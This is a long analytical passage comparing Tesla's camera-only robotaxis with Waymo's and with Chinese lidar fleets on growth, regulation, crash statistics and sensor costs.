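Tesla carried out its plans for monitors and cities several months late and not always in full, but its forecasts of fleet size were much further off. The 500 cars promised for Austin were about 12 times the number registered in all of Texas five months after the deadline, and the hundreds of thousands Musk expected in 2026 were at least 150 times the December fleet. Such forecasts are no guide to how many cars Tesla will run in 2027. By July 2026 Musk and his executives were more guarded, and Tesla (2026) warned in a formal statement that month that "scaling will be non-linear".

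Musk also has a personal stake in how many robotaxis Tesla operates. Kothari points out that the pay package shareholders approved in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of 1 million robotaxis in operation. At a capacity of 125,000 Cybercabs a year, building that many would take eight years, unless Tesla expands its factories or other models count toward the target.

### Does Tesla avoid the work it criticises?

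Like Waymo, Tesla accepts rides only within a boundary. Its first zones in Dallas and Houston covered roughly 25 square miles each, about the size of the smallest service area among the four cities Waymo opened in February 2026. *Tesla doubles Austin Robotaxi service area to 80 square miles* (Reid, 2025) reported that an August 2025 expansion doubled the Austin area from about 40 square miles to 80. The Austin area then grew to 272 square miles early in 2026, 443 in November and 689 in early December.

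A large service area is of little use without enough cars to serve it. If Tesla's 20 cars in June covered 272 square miles, it had about one car per 14 square miles, while Waymo averaged more than two cars per square mile. Tesla announced that month that it covered the whole Austin metropolitan area. According to IT之家, riders have also found places inside the December boundary where the service doesn't accept rides.

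Tesla also test-drives new areas. EVwire reported in 2025 that the company sends out validation vehicles before it allows the service in any area, and that people had spotted them well outside the service boundary. This looks much like Waymo's local testing, and such testing is the part of opening a city that takes longest. Tesla planned to launch in Phoenix and Las Vegas in the first half of 2026, but in July it still described preparations there as under way.

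The manufacturer Luminar told investors in May 2024 that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer that quarter. Tesla uses lidar on test cars to check the distances its camera networks estimate, but doesn't fit it to its robotaxis. This is a modest concession to the case for lidar, since one test car with lidar can check software that thousands of cars will run without it. The investment bank CICC, quoted by 刘, calls Tesla's method "light-map", meaning that it uses maps, but with much less detail than Waymo's.

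Tesla does avoid surveying every street to centimetre accuracy. Its December expansion in Austin added 247 square miles less than a month after the previous one. Waymo, which uses detailed maps, announced nearly 250 square miles across five cities in a single week of October. If HD maps seriously slowed expansion, one would expect a bigger difference.

### Cars without steering wheels

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and the agency investigates afterwards if it has doubts. Many of the standards assume a human driver. The one for car brakes, for example, has long called for a foot control. A company whose design can't comply may ask for an exemption, but federal law has traditionally limited these to 2,500 cars a year for each manufacturer, about 2 per cent of Tesla's Cybercab capacity.

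Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead of relying on an exemption. NHTSA responded with 21 requests about how it had done so and, when Tesla asked for more time, extended the deadline by 30 days to 30 October 2026, 苏 reported. Tesla has kept adding Cybercabs since then. If the agency rejected the certification, the company might have to change the cars or accept the cap of 2,500, and it would already be close to halfway there. Its Model Ys would not be affected because they have ordinary controls, although Kothari reports that Musk also plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals.

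Tesla took on this obstacle to build a cheaper car. The obstacle is unrelated to the use of cameras, since a lidar robotaxi without a steering wheel would face the same questions.

State rules affect where Tesla's robotaxis operate more than federal rules do. Most of the cars are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than many other states. California still requires a human in Tesla's cars because Tesla does not yet have the permits that allow Waymo to offer driverless rides there.

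### The comparison with Waymo, by size and by growth

By any measure of size, Waymo is still ahead.

| Measure | Tesla | Waymo | Waymo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total driverless miles | up to 10 million (December) | 270 million (published in September) | at least 27 times |
| Driverless miles a week | about 1.6 million (December) | 3.9 million (spring average) | 2.4 times |
| Cars | over 1,300 (December) | 4,488 (November) | 3.5 times |
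| Driverless metropolitan areas | 6 (September) | 15 (October) | 2.5 times |

Tesla's car count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which relies on public data and sightings. The count includes some cars with employees driving. Waymo's 270 million miles probably run only to June, because Smart Cities Dive gives 220 million as of March and Waymo's fleet takes about 13 weeks to drive another 50 million. The weekly comparison slightly favours Tesla because Waymo's figure is older. If Waymo's national mileage rose by 18 per cent over the summer, as its California mileage did, its lead would be about 2.9 times.

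That lead was about seven times in mid-October. Using the same formula as for Waymo's fleet, Tesla's daily mileage doubled in

45 days × ln 2 / ln(230,400 / 80,600) ≈ 30 days

Waymo's fleet has been doubling every 1 to 2.5 years. If both trends continued, Tesla would pass Waymo's spring mileage in the second week of January 2027.

If Tesla's trend continued for a whole year, its cars would be driving more than a billion miles a day by December 2027, about an eighth of all the driving in the United States. That would take some 6 million robotaxis, so the rate has to fall, but the past six weeks of data don't show when. Small fleets can also grow by a high percentage more easily. Adding 1,000 cars to a fleet of 300 more than quadruples it, while adding 1,000 to Waymo's 4,488 raises it by 22 per cent.

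Counting the cars each company adds is therefore fairer. Tesla went from just over 300 Cybercabs in service in Austin to more than 1,000 on the Texas register in under eight weeks, or about 90 a week. Some registered cars may not be carrying riders yet, so the true pace could be lower. Waymo has been adding about 23 a week. Tesla's installed capacity would allow 2,400 a week, enough to match Waymo's fleet in two weeks. This is the best evidence so far that camera-only fleets can spread faster, though Tesla's advantage comes mostly from owning a car factory and only partly from leaving out lidar.

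Comparisons with Waymo's early years are less useful. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla took about 17 months. But Waymo was doing research with test drivers for most of that decade, and Tesla began with better chips, better AI methods and billions of miles of customer driving.

At this speed of growth, Tesla would also have to halve its incident rate every month to keep the number of incidents constant, while Waymo would have to do so every six months under its plan.

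### Waymo's "false summit" and Tesla's customer cars

In the last of ten lessons it published in August 2026, Waymo objects to Tesla's method, arguing that a company cannot safely reach driverless operation by improving driver assistance. Waymo says the system has to be purpose-built, tested on closed courses and then toughened by "the uncompromising experience of driving without a human in the car". According to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Waymo also holds that neither billions of simulated miles nor millions of supervised ones can replace that experience.

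The reasoning is that an attentive driver hides the software's worst mistakes by preventing them. If a customer takes the wheel as the car drifts towards a closed lane, Tesla learns that something was going wrong, but not whether the software would have corrected itself or how it would have handled the roadworks beyond the cones. People also choose when to switch the system on, and many will avoid using it where it performs badly.

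Tesla's answer is the amount of data it can collect. Its customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD by October 2025, and it had 1.74 million active subscriptions a year later. An event that happens once in a million miles would have occurred about 6,000 times in those 6 billion miles, but only about 270 times in all of Waymo's driverless driving. Tesla can train on these events if it can find them among the recordings. When a customer handles one well, such as by passing a fallen ladder, the network can copy their driving.

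Waymo's own record gives some support to both sides. Its cars began passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after years of testing with specialists at the wheel, so supervised testing didn't reveal every fault. But these faults also appeared after more than 100 million driverless miles, so driverless driving doesn't reveal every fault early either. Tesla now runs driverless taxis in six metropolitan areas using software that grew out of driver assistance, which rules out the strong claim that driver assistance can't lead to driverless service. Waymo's actual claim is that this route isn't safe, and mileage totals can't settle that.

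Customers' cars are also supposed to become robotaxis. On the October 2025 earnings call, Musk said that millions of Teslas already on the road would become self-driving "with a software update", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. If this worked for even a tenth of current FSD subscribers, Tesla would have 174,000 potential robotaxis, nearly nine times Waymo's target for the end of 2027. No private owner has the driverless software yet. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported in October that Tesla now promises it for customers' cars in 2027. The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with HW3, the computer Tesla began installing in 2019, so it is unclear whether a software update alone would be enough for older cars.

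Private buyers may be able to get a Cybercab sooner, by the end of 2026. According to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026), they won't be able to use it, presumably because a car with no steering wheel can't go anywhere until Tesla releases the driverless software to owners.

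## Is the sensor-rich fleet safer, and does safety set the pace?

Tesla's fleet began to grow quickly only when the company removed the safety monitors from its cars, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways in November because its cars kept entering closed lanes. In both cases, a judgement about safety changed the pace of expansion more than sensor prices or a lack of maps did. Waymo's crash record supports firmer conclusions than Tesla's because Waymo has driven many more driverless miles.

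### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Since 2021, a NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo's researchers count the company's crashes in these reports, divide by its driverless miles, and compare that rate with human crash rates based on police records from the same counties.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first two papers. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 per cent below the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent below. The second, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96 per cent,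 and gives 92 per cent for crashes with pedestrians and 85 per cent for suspected serious injuries.

The last figure rests on very few crashes. At the benchmark rate Waymo uses now, human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so an 85 per cent reduction means Waymo had about two. With a count that small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 40 to 98 per cent.

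In its newest and much larger release, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Human crashes over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99) |
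| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo. The crash counts are calculated from those figures, and the intervals from the counts, so the intervals reflect chance variation but not errors in the benchmark.

Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, which implies about three such crashes, roughly the same total as 100 million miles later. It therefore seems to have had none in those additional miles, where its earlier rate would have produced about two. That is not very surprising, since it would happen by luck about one time in six. The count could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious-injury only when a police report confirms the injury, and some reports arrive late.

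Waymo makes two adjustments that raise the human benchmark. It assumes that drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the areas of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a reader has to trust Waymo's researchers to have done them well. The serious-injury result hardly depends on them, because the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference.

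The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeways where Waymo has had a lot of trouble recently. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day and that none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to mapped urban roads as a limit on the data, and Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

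Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, because people usually claim for damage whether or not they called the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars from the same postcodes. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. They also had fewer claims than the newest human-driven cars, though by a slightly smaller margin. The method is independent of Waymo's other work, but the study is not independent of Waymo, because company employees helped write it.

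### The insurers' institute checks the record

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes of Level 4 cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, instead of raising the human figures to allow for missing reports. A crash passed if at least two of them agreed that a reasonable person would have called, and only 22 per cent did, even with the doubtful cases included.

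That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's own estimate was almost the same, at 82 per cent, although the two teams built their benchmarks very differently.

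The benchmarks differ widely in some places. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets its cars use, while the institute's area includes the suburbs. By the institute's figures, Waymo's total crash rate in San Francisco was only 35 per cent below the human rate, by far the smallest gap among the three cities with a reasonable sample.

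In Austin, the fourth city, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. By Waymo's own data, its injury-crash rate was 84 per cent below the human rate over the 21 million miles it has since driven there.

Waymo's cars rarely cause the crashes they are in. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions, another driver hit the Waymo. Waymos ran into the car ahead at a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. The study found no improvement in crashes with cyclists, but it included only three.

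The data favour Waymo somewhat in two ways. Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people on board to hurt. Electrek also pointed out that about half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, which may help explain why Waymo's were less severe. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to cities Waymo hasn't entered yet.

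The institute's study is the best evidence that Waymo's safety advantage is real. The researchers do not work for Waymo, and they chose a method that Waymo does not use. But the institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness.

### How many miles does it take?

None of these studies settles whether Waymo's cars are less likely to be in a fatal crash, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose they occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

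P(no crash) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet has had no fatal crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below r once this chance falls to 5 per cent. That happens when rn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3 (the same 3 as in the formula for test miles in a new city), so

miles needed = 3 / r

The US fatality rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Showing this for more common outcomes takes far fewer miles. The times in the table assume that Waymo drives 3.9 million miles a week, its spring average, and that Tesla drives about 1.6 million, its pace in early December.

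| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none | At Waymo's pace | At Tesla's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, US average | 0.0109 | 275 million | 70 weeks | 172 weeks |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash, IIHS cities | 0.022 | 136 million | 35 weeks | 85 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days | 8 days |
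| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | under 2 days | 3 to 4 days |

The institute's figure, in the second row, is the fairer test of a robotaxi fleet because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash on ordinary city streets. The national figure counts each death once, however many cars were in the crash, and includes quiet freeways. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

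The simple formula applies only until the first death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 with one fatal crash and 6.30 with two, which raises the second row to about 215 million and 285 million miles respectively. Waymo's total lies between those figures, so one fatal crash more or less still changes the answer, even if a Waymo did not cause it.

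Waymo's engineers knew early on that they would have to rely on less severe crashes to measure safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that comparing drivers on minor events takes fewer miles because those events are frequent, and that a large difference between two drivers can be detected in fewer miles than a small one. The large difference is why Waymo could show a clear reduction in serious-injury crashes after 56.7 million miles and about two such crashes.

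Tesla has reported at most 10 million driverless miles. Even if none of them involved a serious injury, that would be too few to show that its cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, though at its current pace Tesla would have enough by the end of December. Waymo has had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or about one per 90 million, so Tesla would need another 260 million miles without one to show that its rate is no worse than Waymo's.

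### Tesla's crashes

Tesla blacked out the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports to NHTSA for the first ten months. It published them in May 2026, and Electrek found 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all involving a Model Y with a safety monitor on board.

Most of the cars no longer carry monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026. Nineteen happened with a monitor in the car, and two of those caused injuries. The other 24 involved driverless cars, and one of those crashes put someone in hospital.

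Motorhead writes that Tesla's driverless crashes "surged" from three a month in May through July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage was rising faster. Tesla drove roughly 450,000 driverless miles in August and a little over a million in September, so crashes per million miles fell from about 20 to about 6. The crash counts are too small for either rate to be reliable.

Many of the crashes were trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists a pothole hit at 5 mph, a car rear-ended in traffic and a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph. Four of the eight Cybercabs were driverless, all in Austin. The other four had a steering wheel and a human supervisor, and one of them hit a passenger car in Florida at 53 mph.

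Five of the 43 crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In one, according to Electrek (2026), the software would not move the car forward, so a remote operator took over and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In another, the operator hit a construction barricade. These were human errors, but the operators had usually taken over because the software had stopped driving. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive cars remotely, so outsiders can't tell whether five crashes is many.

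### Why the two companies' rates are hard to compare

Tesla's driverless cars have crashed about 12 times per million miles, based on 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles. Whether that rate is good depends on which crashes one counts.

| Driver | Crashes counted | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, IIHS cities | Reported to police | 4.06 |
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 |
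| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | All public-road crashes in federal filings | 7.4 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | All in federal filings | 12 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | If 22% were serious enough to report to police | 2.6 |

The last row uses the share that the institute found for all companies, which is probably too low for Tesla. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so Tesla no longer has to report some of the minor scrapes that were common in Waymo's earlier reports. The true figure for crashes a person would report is between 2.6 and 12, so Tesla's cars could be anywhere from somewhat safer than human drivers to three times worse.

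The same problem undermines a widely repeated claim from February. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. The estimate divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes. It left out miles driven without passengers, which make up almost half of Waymo's total in California, and it counted contacts that a human driver would never report.

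Injuries are a better basis for comparison because the companies have to report all of them. Tesla has had one injury crash in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 0.5 per million. Waymo's rate in Austin, where Tesla has done most of its driverless driving, is 0.52. A single crash is weak evidence, and Tesla's true rate could be as high as 2.8. That is below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for the city but above the institute's benchmark of 1.42. So far there is no sign in the injury record that Tesla's cars are more dangerous than people, but one crash is too few to establish that they are as safe as Waymo's.

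Better data would resolve most of this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo volunteers detailed mileage. Tesla occasionally publishes totals without breaking them down by city or month, and its December total may include supervised miles. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with supervised and unsupervised miles listed separately, and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

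### Taking out the monitor

A company has to decide to remove its monitors before it has driverless miles to learn from, and the formula shows that statistics can help little at that point. Waymo's 2020 paper drew on 6.1 million miles with trained operators, less than half the distance needed to show a lower rate of serious injuries even if none had occurred. Tesla had at most about 800,000 paid miles when it began carrying the public without monitors in January 2026. That is barely enough to show a lower rate of injuries of any kind if none had occurred, and its monitored cars had already had some.

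Waymo decides such questions with what it calls a safety case, a structured argument that the software poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving. Waymo says it uses crash statistics to check that judgement afterwards, not to replace it. Tesla has published no comparable document for its robotaxis. Loynds reports that Tesla kept an 11 p.m. curfew in Austin before moving to round-the-clock service, an easy way to limit risk while it gained experience.

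The decision therefore depends on both the quality of a company's software and how much risk the company will accept, so Tesla's rapid growth since the summer is only partial evidence that its software was ready. The crash rate over the next 100 million miles will be better evidence.

### Cruise, regulators and public trust

Cruise, a General Motors company that was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023, shows what happens when a company gets safety wrong. On 2 October that year, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had not detected that she was underneath.

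California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, after officials learned that Cruise hadn't told them about the dragging. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide that month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

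The crash began with a human driver's mistake, and one crash is almost no evidence of a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did find that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo in their early driverless service in San Francisco, based on about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. But the regulator acted on this crash and on Cruise's handling of it. Teoh and colleagues group the Cruise crash with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

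Regulators have more often slowed companies down than stopped them. NHTSA investigated Avride, another robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 to update the software. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) dates the agency's review of that car to the day it began carrying passengers, before it had any crash record. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

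Public anger doesn't follow the injury statistics closely either. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, protests broke out after Waymos hit animals in San Francisco, including a small off-leash dog, though none of the crash comparisons include dogs. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars may operate there.

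This will get harder as fleets grow. If Waymo ran 20,000 cars at 190 miles a day with its present rate of serious-injury crashes, it would have about 15 such crashes a year. Human drivers would have nearly 300 over the same distance. Any of the 15 could lead to an investigation or a suspension, and so could the way the company answered questions about it. Tesla would face the same problem with a fleet of that size, without a comparable safety record to cite.

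### How much is due to lidar and maps?

The crash data can't confirm Waymo's claim that its safety record is due to its sensors. Eric Teoh, the lead author of the institute's study, told Claims Journal (2026) that the cars don't get distracted, don't get drunk and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. A camera-only car has the same advantages.

The types of crash that Waymo avoids fit this explanation at least as well. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions where human drivers would have had 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes where they would have had 72. People often have those crashes because they run a red light, misjudge a gap or leave the road at speed. Good software that obeyed the signals and drove at a sensible speed would prevent many of them with cameras alone. Waymo reduced rear-end collisions by only 48 per cent, largely because other drivers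 usually run into the Waymo, and its lidar cannot stop them.

Lidar should matter most in the dark and in bad weather. About 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human ones. This doesn't mean Waymo drives badly at night, because a taxi service may do more of its driving then. Nobody can calculate crash rates for these conditions without mileage broken down by light and weather. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility is a reason to expect a difference between lidar and camera-only cars, but it doesn't measure one.

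Cruise is the best evidence that sensors and maps alone don't make a fleet safe. Its cars had lidar, radar, cameras and HD maps, and drove in the same city as Waymo's in the same years, yet they crashed more often. Avride's cars also carry lidar. Software quality and a company's care evidently make a large difference among fleets with similar sensors, so a difference in safety between Waymo and Tesla would not by itself show that the sensors caused it.

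A proper test would run the same software with and without lidar, or with and without the map, over millions of miles. Waymo has trained its models with some sensors missing, but it has published no crash figures from that training. Testing this on public roads would mean knowingly running a less capable car, which Waymo has no reason to do. The nearest substitute will be Tesla's record in Austin, where both companies now drive many of the same streets, once Tesla has driven enough miles there and published the results.

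## What do companies that combine sensors and maps differently show?

Waymo and Tesla differ in their sensors, maps, software, access to a car factory, the age of their programmes and the risk they will accept. If Tesla's fleet overtook Waymo's next year, comparing the two companies couldn't show whether the reason was Tesla's lack of lidar or its production line. Other developers combine these features differently.

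Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, runs a large lidar fleet in China, as do the specialists Pony.ai and WeRide. Amazon's Zoox also uses lidar and designed its own car without a steering wheel. The Israeli company Mobileye builds its maps from data that customers' cars collect. Wayve, based in London, trains a single neural network to drive without HD maps. The Chinese carmaker XPeng has built a robotaxi with neither lidar nor HD maps.

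| Company | Sensors | HD map | Vehicle cost | Robotaxis | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | about $28,000 (2024) | probably over 1,200 | 30 cities, including tests (October) |
| Pony.ai | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | equipment 70% cheaper than the previous generation's | 2,768 (30 September) | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai, Zagreb and others |
| WeRide | Over 20, including lidar | Yes | – | over 2,300 (31 October) | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and others |
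| Zoox | Cameras, lidar, radar, infrared | Yes | – | – | Las Vegas and San Francisco, both opened in 2025 |
| Mobileye | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes, from customers' cars | – | – | Tests with Volkswagen |
| Wayve | Depends on the carmaker | No | – | no driverless service in September | London trials planned |
| XPeng | Cameras, no lidar | No | consumer version about $58,000 | trial cars | Guangzhou |

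The fleet counts for Pony.ai and WeRide come from their third-quarter filings, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Both counts probably include cars that still carry staff. Apollo Go's count is an estimate based on distance driven. 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or 1.6 million miles a week. That would take about 1,200 cars if each averaged 190 miles a day, as Waymo's do, and more if they drove less.

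City counts are even looser. Apollo Go's 30 cities include London, where it is only testing.

### Chinese fleets and the price of lidar

A robotaxi can carry lidar and still be cheap. Baidu put the price of its RT6, an electric van with four long-range lidars, at 204,600 yuan in 2024, then about $28,000. That is less than the $36,000 that Morgan Stanley estimates for Tesla's Model Y robotaxi. Spread over 150,000 paid miles, the RT6's price comes to about 19 cents a mile. At Hesai's 2025 price of $200 each, four lidars would make up about 3 per cent of the van's price.

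Pony.ai's seventh-generation cars carry nine lidars, more than twice as many as Waymo's latest system. Even so, the parts for their self-driving equipment cost 70 per cent less than in the previous generation, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). A 70 per cent cut to Morgan Stanley's estimate for the equipment on Waymo's Jaguar would leave $36,000 to $39,000, which is close to the middle estimate for the Ojai and less than half the bank's own estimate of $85,000. The two companies started from different hardware, so this only shows that a fall of that size is possible.

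Part of the saving comes from having carmakers build the robotaxis, whereas Waymo has rebuilt finished cars in a separate plant in Arizona. Toyota, BAIC and GAC each build a model for Pony.ai, and all three models now run driverless commercial services. Farizon, Geely's commercial-vehicle brand, builds WeRide's van, the GXR. RoboSense, another Chinese lidar maker, supplies the van's lidars. AutoTechInsight's *RoboSense's advanced digital lidar selected for WeRide and Farizon's Robotaxi GXR* described the deal as covering thousands of vehicles.

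Their fleets have also been growing faster than Waymo's. WeRide's grew 26 per cent, from over 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July to over 2,300 at the end of October. That is about 36 cars a week, a rate that would double the fleet in nine months. Pony.ai would have to add about 56 a week in the last quarter to reach its target of 3,500 cars by New Year. Waymo has been adding about 23 a week and Tesla about 90. WeRide and Pony.ai both use lidar and detailed maps, so their expanding faster than Waymo, though more slowly than Tesla, is hard to explain if lidar and maps are the main limit on growth.

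Pony.ai says its lidar cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now each earn enough to cover the direct costs of running them, and WeRide says the same of its cars in Guangzhou. WeRide reported an average of 21 rides per car per day in China, close to the 24 or so that Waymo's cars average in California. Fares are much lower in Chinese cities than in American ones, so if lidar cars can cover their direct costs there, the sensors are unlikely to stop them from doing so in Los Angeles.

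Neither company makes money overall. 虎嗅网 points out that Pony.ai's per-car profit doesn't cover research, overseas expansion or the first months in a new city. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research in the third quarter, and its adjusted loss grew by 22 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). These are mostly software development costs, which a camera-only company has too.

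Chinese companies have also found a way to share the capital cost that worries Waymo's critics. Abroad, they mostly supply the technology while local partners own and run the cars, as Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) described. Pony.ai's partners buy the cars and pay a licence fee for as long as the cars run, and they have committed to more than 4,000 cars, according to 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. This spreads the expense but doesn't remove it, so a partner still has to believe that the car will earn back its price.

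The low prices won't reach American streets directly. The 127.5 per cent tariff that Waymo pays on its vans would raise the cost of a $28,000 RT6 to about $64,000, and the US ban on Chinese driving software would keep it out anyway. A camera-only car built in China would also be cheap. But the RT6 shows that the price difference between lidar and camera-only cars can shrink to a few thousand dollars once a carmaker installs the sensors in large numbers.

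### Madrid and Zagreb

Unlike Waymo's launches, WeRide's launch in Madrid has a published date for the start of mapping. WeRide and Uber announced the service in June 2026. Spain licensed WeRide's cars for public roads in September, which marked the formal start of mapping in the Madrid area, according to the company's filing. Monika (2026) reported in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* that WeRide still planned to open by the end of the year.

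If WeRide keeps to that plan, mapping, local testing and preparation for passengers in Madrid will together have taken four months at most. Before that, it was waiting for a licence. WeRide may well begin with staff in the cars, so this can't be compared with a driverless opening by Waymo, but the mapping would still have taken no more than four months.

Pony.ai's ride service in Zagreb shows how long the stage after mapping can last. The service began on 8 April 2026, so the company had already mapped the streets it was using by then. The first driverless trial for invited passengers came about five months later, in September. By the end of October the cars had driven over 200,000 kilometres, or about 124,000 miles. Over that distance, they had a 95 per cent chance of meeting any local peculiarity that turns up on average once every 41,000 miles, and a lower chance of meeting rarer ones.

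### Wayve's 90 cities in 90 days

Wayve has shown most clearly that a car can drive without an HD map. In 2025 its cars drove in 90 cities in 90 days, across several countries, with a trained person at the wheel. No company that depends on detailed maps could have kept that schedule. At the pace assumed earlier for Chicago, ten mapping cars would need more than four years to record 90 cities of that size, though most of the cities Wayve visited were smaller.

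The tour tested how well one model handles unfamiliar streets. Road signs, lane markings and the side of the road people drive on all vary between countries, so a system that had only memorised London would have failed quickly. Being able to handle unfamiliar streets is a large advantage for driver assistance, which has to work wherever the customer drives.

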